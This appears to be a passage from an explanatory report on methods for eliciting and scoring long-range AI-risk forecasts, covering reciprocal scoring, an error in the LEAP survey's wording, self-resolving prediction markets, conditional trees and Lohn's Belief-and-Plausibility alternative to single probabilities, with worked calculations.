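Secret evidence creates the same incentive, because a forecaster gains nothing from information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A large team would probably find an obscure article this way, but everyone on it would probably miss an AI company's confidential test results.

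Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still see great value in reciprocal scoring, even if its benefits turn out to be modest and limited to the next one to five years. It would help elicit more careful forecasts, but a good score would not prove that they were accurate.

### How LEAP misreported one of its questions

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panellists to forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. The original report presented this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim.

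*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) drew attention to the wording, and the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out why it matters. Take someone who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Their expected percentage is

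0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scores this question by squared error, so this person's best answer is 36%, even though they put the probability of rapid progress at 23%. Under absolute error, their best answer would be 20%. It is no easier to infer the probability of rapid progress from the published figure. With the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would imply a probability of only 4%.

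Few panellists probably did this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one, a superforecaster, said afterwards that he had misread the question. Nobody knows how many others misread it, so the answers are hard to interpret even with the correct wording.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but anyone can count the panel's votes. It also said that the error didn't affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepts that the criticism concerns only one of 18 questions.

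titotal's solution is to ask for the probability of rapid progress directly, and then ask separately how the panel will vote. The first answer gives the expert's opinion and the second can be scored. In its report on the eighth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute says that it asked panellists when they expected rapid progress to arrive.

### Markets that settle on a later forecast

A self-resolving market pays traders according to what a later trader believes. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that works as follows:

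1. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and give a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing.
3. When it closes, the last forecast stands in for the true answer.
4. The last few traders get a flat fee. Everyone else gains or loses money depending on whether they moved the forecast closer to the last one.

The payment for moving the forecast from *p* to *q*, when the last forecast is *r*, is

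payment = stake × [r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

Suppose the stake is $1,000 and a trader moves the forecast of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 30%. The trader earns $55 if the last forecast is 35% and loses $26 if it is 20%.

Because the market can close within weeks, traders don't have to wait until 2100 for their money. They can also profit from correctly forecasting human extinction, which is impossible in an ordinary market.

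The random closing time and the flat fee are meant to keep traders honest. A trader who knew that the next one would set the final answer could try to mislead that person. If many traders with their own evidence come in between, a false forecast has little effect on the last trader, and the best strategy is to report honestly.

The number of later traders needed depends on how much each one knows. If each has a private clue that points to the right answer 80% of the time, then by the paper's formula, 21 later traders are enough for a trader to expect a final forecast within one percentage point of their own belief. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149. Clues about AI in 2100 may well be right even less often.

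The proof also assumes that traders start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly, and have clues whose errors are independent. People who disagree about AI risk often start from very different beliefs, and many have read the same papers. If a popular paper is wrong, traders who rely on it will seem to confirm one another, and the market will pay them for agreeing.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a market that settles on its own price a bubble with no fundamental value. That description fits an ordinary exchange settled on its closing price better than it fits Srinivasan and colleagues' design, in which honest forecasting is a stable outcome. Everyone repeating the first forecast is also a stable outcome, but nobody would make money that way.

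There is little practical evidence on whether self-resolving markets are accurate. One market on scientific replications settled on its final prices because the replications were taking too long, and those prices predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so this doesn't show that they would have been as accurate in a self-resolving market. Srinivasan and colleagues consider experiments the most important next step.

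### Near-term events that would change a long-run forecast

Conditional trees link a long-run forecast to events that people can observe sooner. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate, then turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

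One question is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have seriously restricted people's rights or access to basic services, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Suppose an expert puts the chance of extinction at 17%, the average among the experts in the study. The expert also thinks such an event has a 30% chance of happening by 2030 in a world that is heading for extinction, and a 10% chance otherwise. These two figures are invented for illustration. If the event happens, Bayes' rule gives

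new probability = (0.17 × 0.30) / (0.17 × 0.30 + 0.83 × 0.10) = 38%

If it doesn't happen,

new probability = (0.17 × 0.70) / (0.17 × 0.70 + 0.83 × 0.90) = 14%

The expert should expect a 13% chance of the large increase and an 87% chance of the small decrease. A sceptic who starts at 0.4% and accepts the same two figures would move only to 1.2% if the event happened. Both would treat the event as equally strong evidence, but their forecasts would still be far apart.

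To compare questions, McCaslin and colleagues asked eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, how likely each event was and how it would change their estimates. A question scored highly if its answer was likely to change those estimates a lot. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The highest-scoring question was about an AI-caused event with many deaths and an inadequate response.

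These scores measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should. The eight forecasters also worked quickly on unusually hard questions and were relatively unworried about AI. The worried experts found questions about alignment, meaning whether AI systems have the goals their developers intend, more informative than the superforecasters did. A tree built with only one of these groups could leave out questions that would change the other group's minds.

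The method makes forecasters commit to how they will interpret the evidence. When the questions resolve in 2030, McCaslin and colleagues can check whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. An organiser could also run a market or a Cooke-weighted panel on the near-term events. But someone would still have to judge how strongly each event points to extinction, and scoring the near-term forecasts cannot test that judgment.

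### Doing without a single probability

Lohn (2026) argues that the problem starts with asking for a probability at all. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief published in May 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, so you know that between one and four of the six have stars. If you assume the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. Lohn thinks a single figure hides how much of it rests on ignorance.

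Experts would instead divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The first part is called Belief. Plausibility is everything except the second part. Lohn calculates probability by leaving out ignorance:

probability = certainty that it will happen / (certainty that it will + certainty that it won't)

Two experts can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons.

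| | Will happen (Belief) | Won't happen | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Mostly ignorant expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

This information is useful to a policymaker, who has much more reason to pay for research before making an irreversible decision if the 25% comes from the second expert. It could also help show where experts disagree, because a worried expert and a sceptic may see equally little evidence for a catastrophe but differ about the evidence against it.

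Combining experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the rest of their certainty to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a combined Belief in a catastrophe of 4.2% and another gives 3%. If both leave the rest unassigned because they don't know, both rules give 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results, and that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. Nobody can check a Belief about 2100 any sooner than a probability. Lohn says the main aim is to describe and communicate risk better, rather than to measure it more accurately.

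The strongest reason to keep probabilities is that decisions imply them. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster that does $100 billion in damage. For a government that cares only about expected costs, the safeguard is worth buying if the disaster is more than 1% likely, so whether it buys shows if it is acting as though the chance is above or below 1%. The second expert's Belief of 0.1% and Plausibility of 99.7% are on opposite sides of 1%, so they don't determine whether to buy the safeguard without a further rule.

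Lohn's formula is one such rule, and it gives 25%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give about 50%. Both estimates favour the safeguard, but they could lead to different decisions about a $40 billion safeguard. A government could also decide to act whenever a disaster is plausible enough, but it would have to pay for protection against many threats just because nobody knows much about them.

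A decision shows only which side of a threshold someone's estimate falls on, so it doesn't require a precise probability. In the example, any estimate between 2% and 60% would justify the $1 billion safeguard. Lohn also recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities and add two questions about how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. A panel could ask all three questions, although the extra answers would be as hard to check as the probability.
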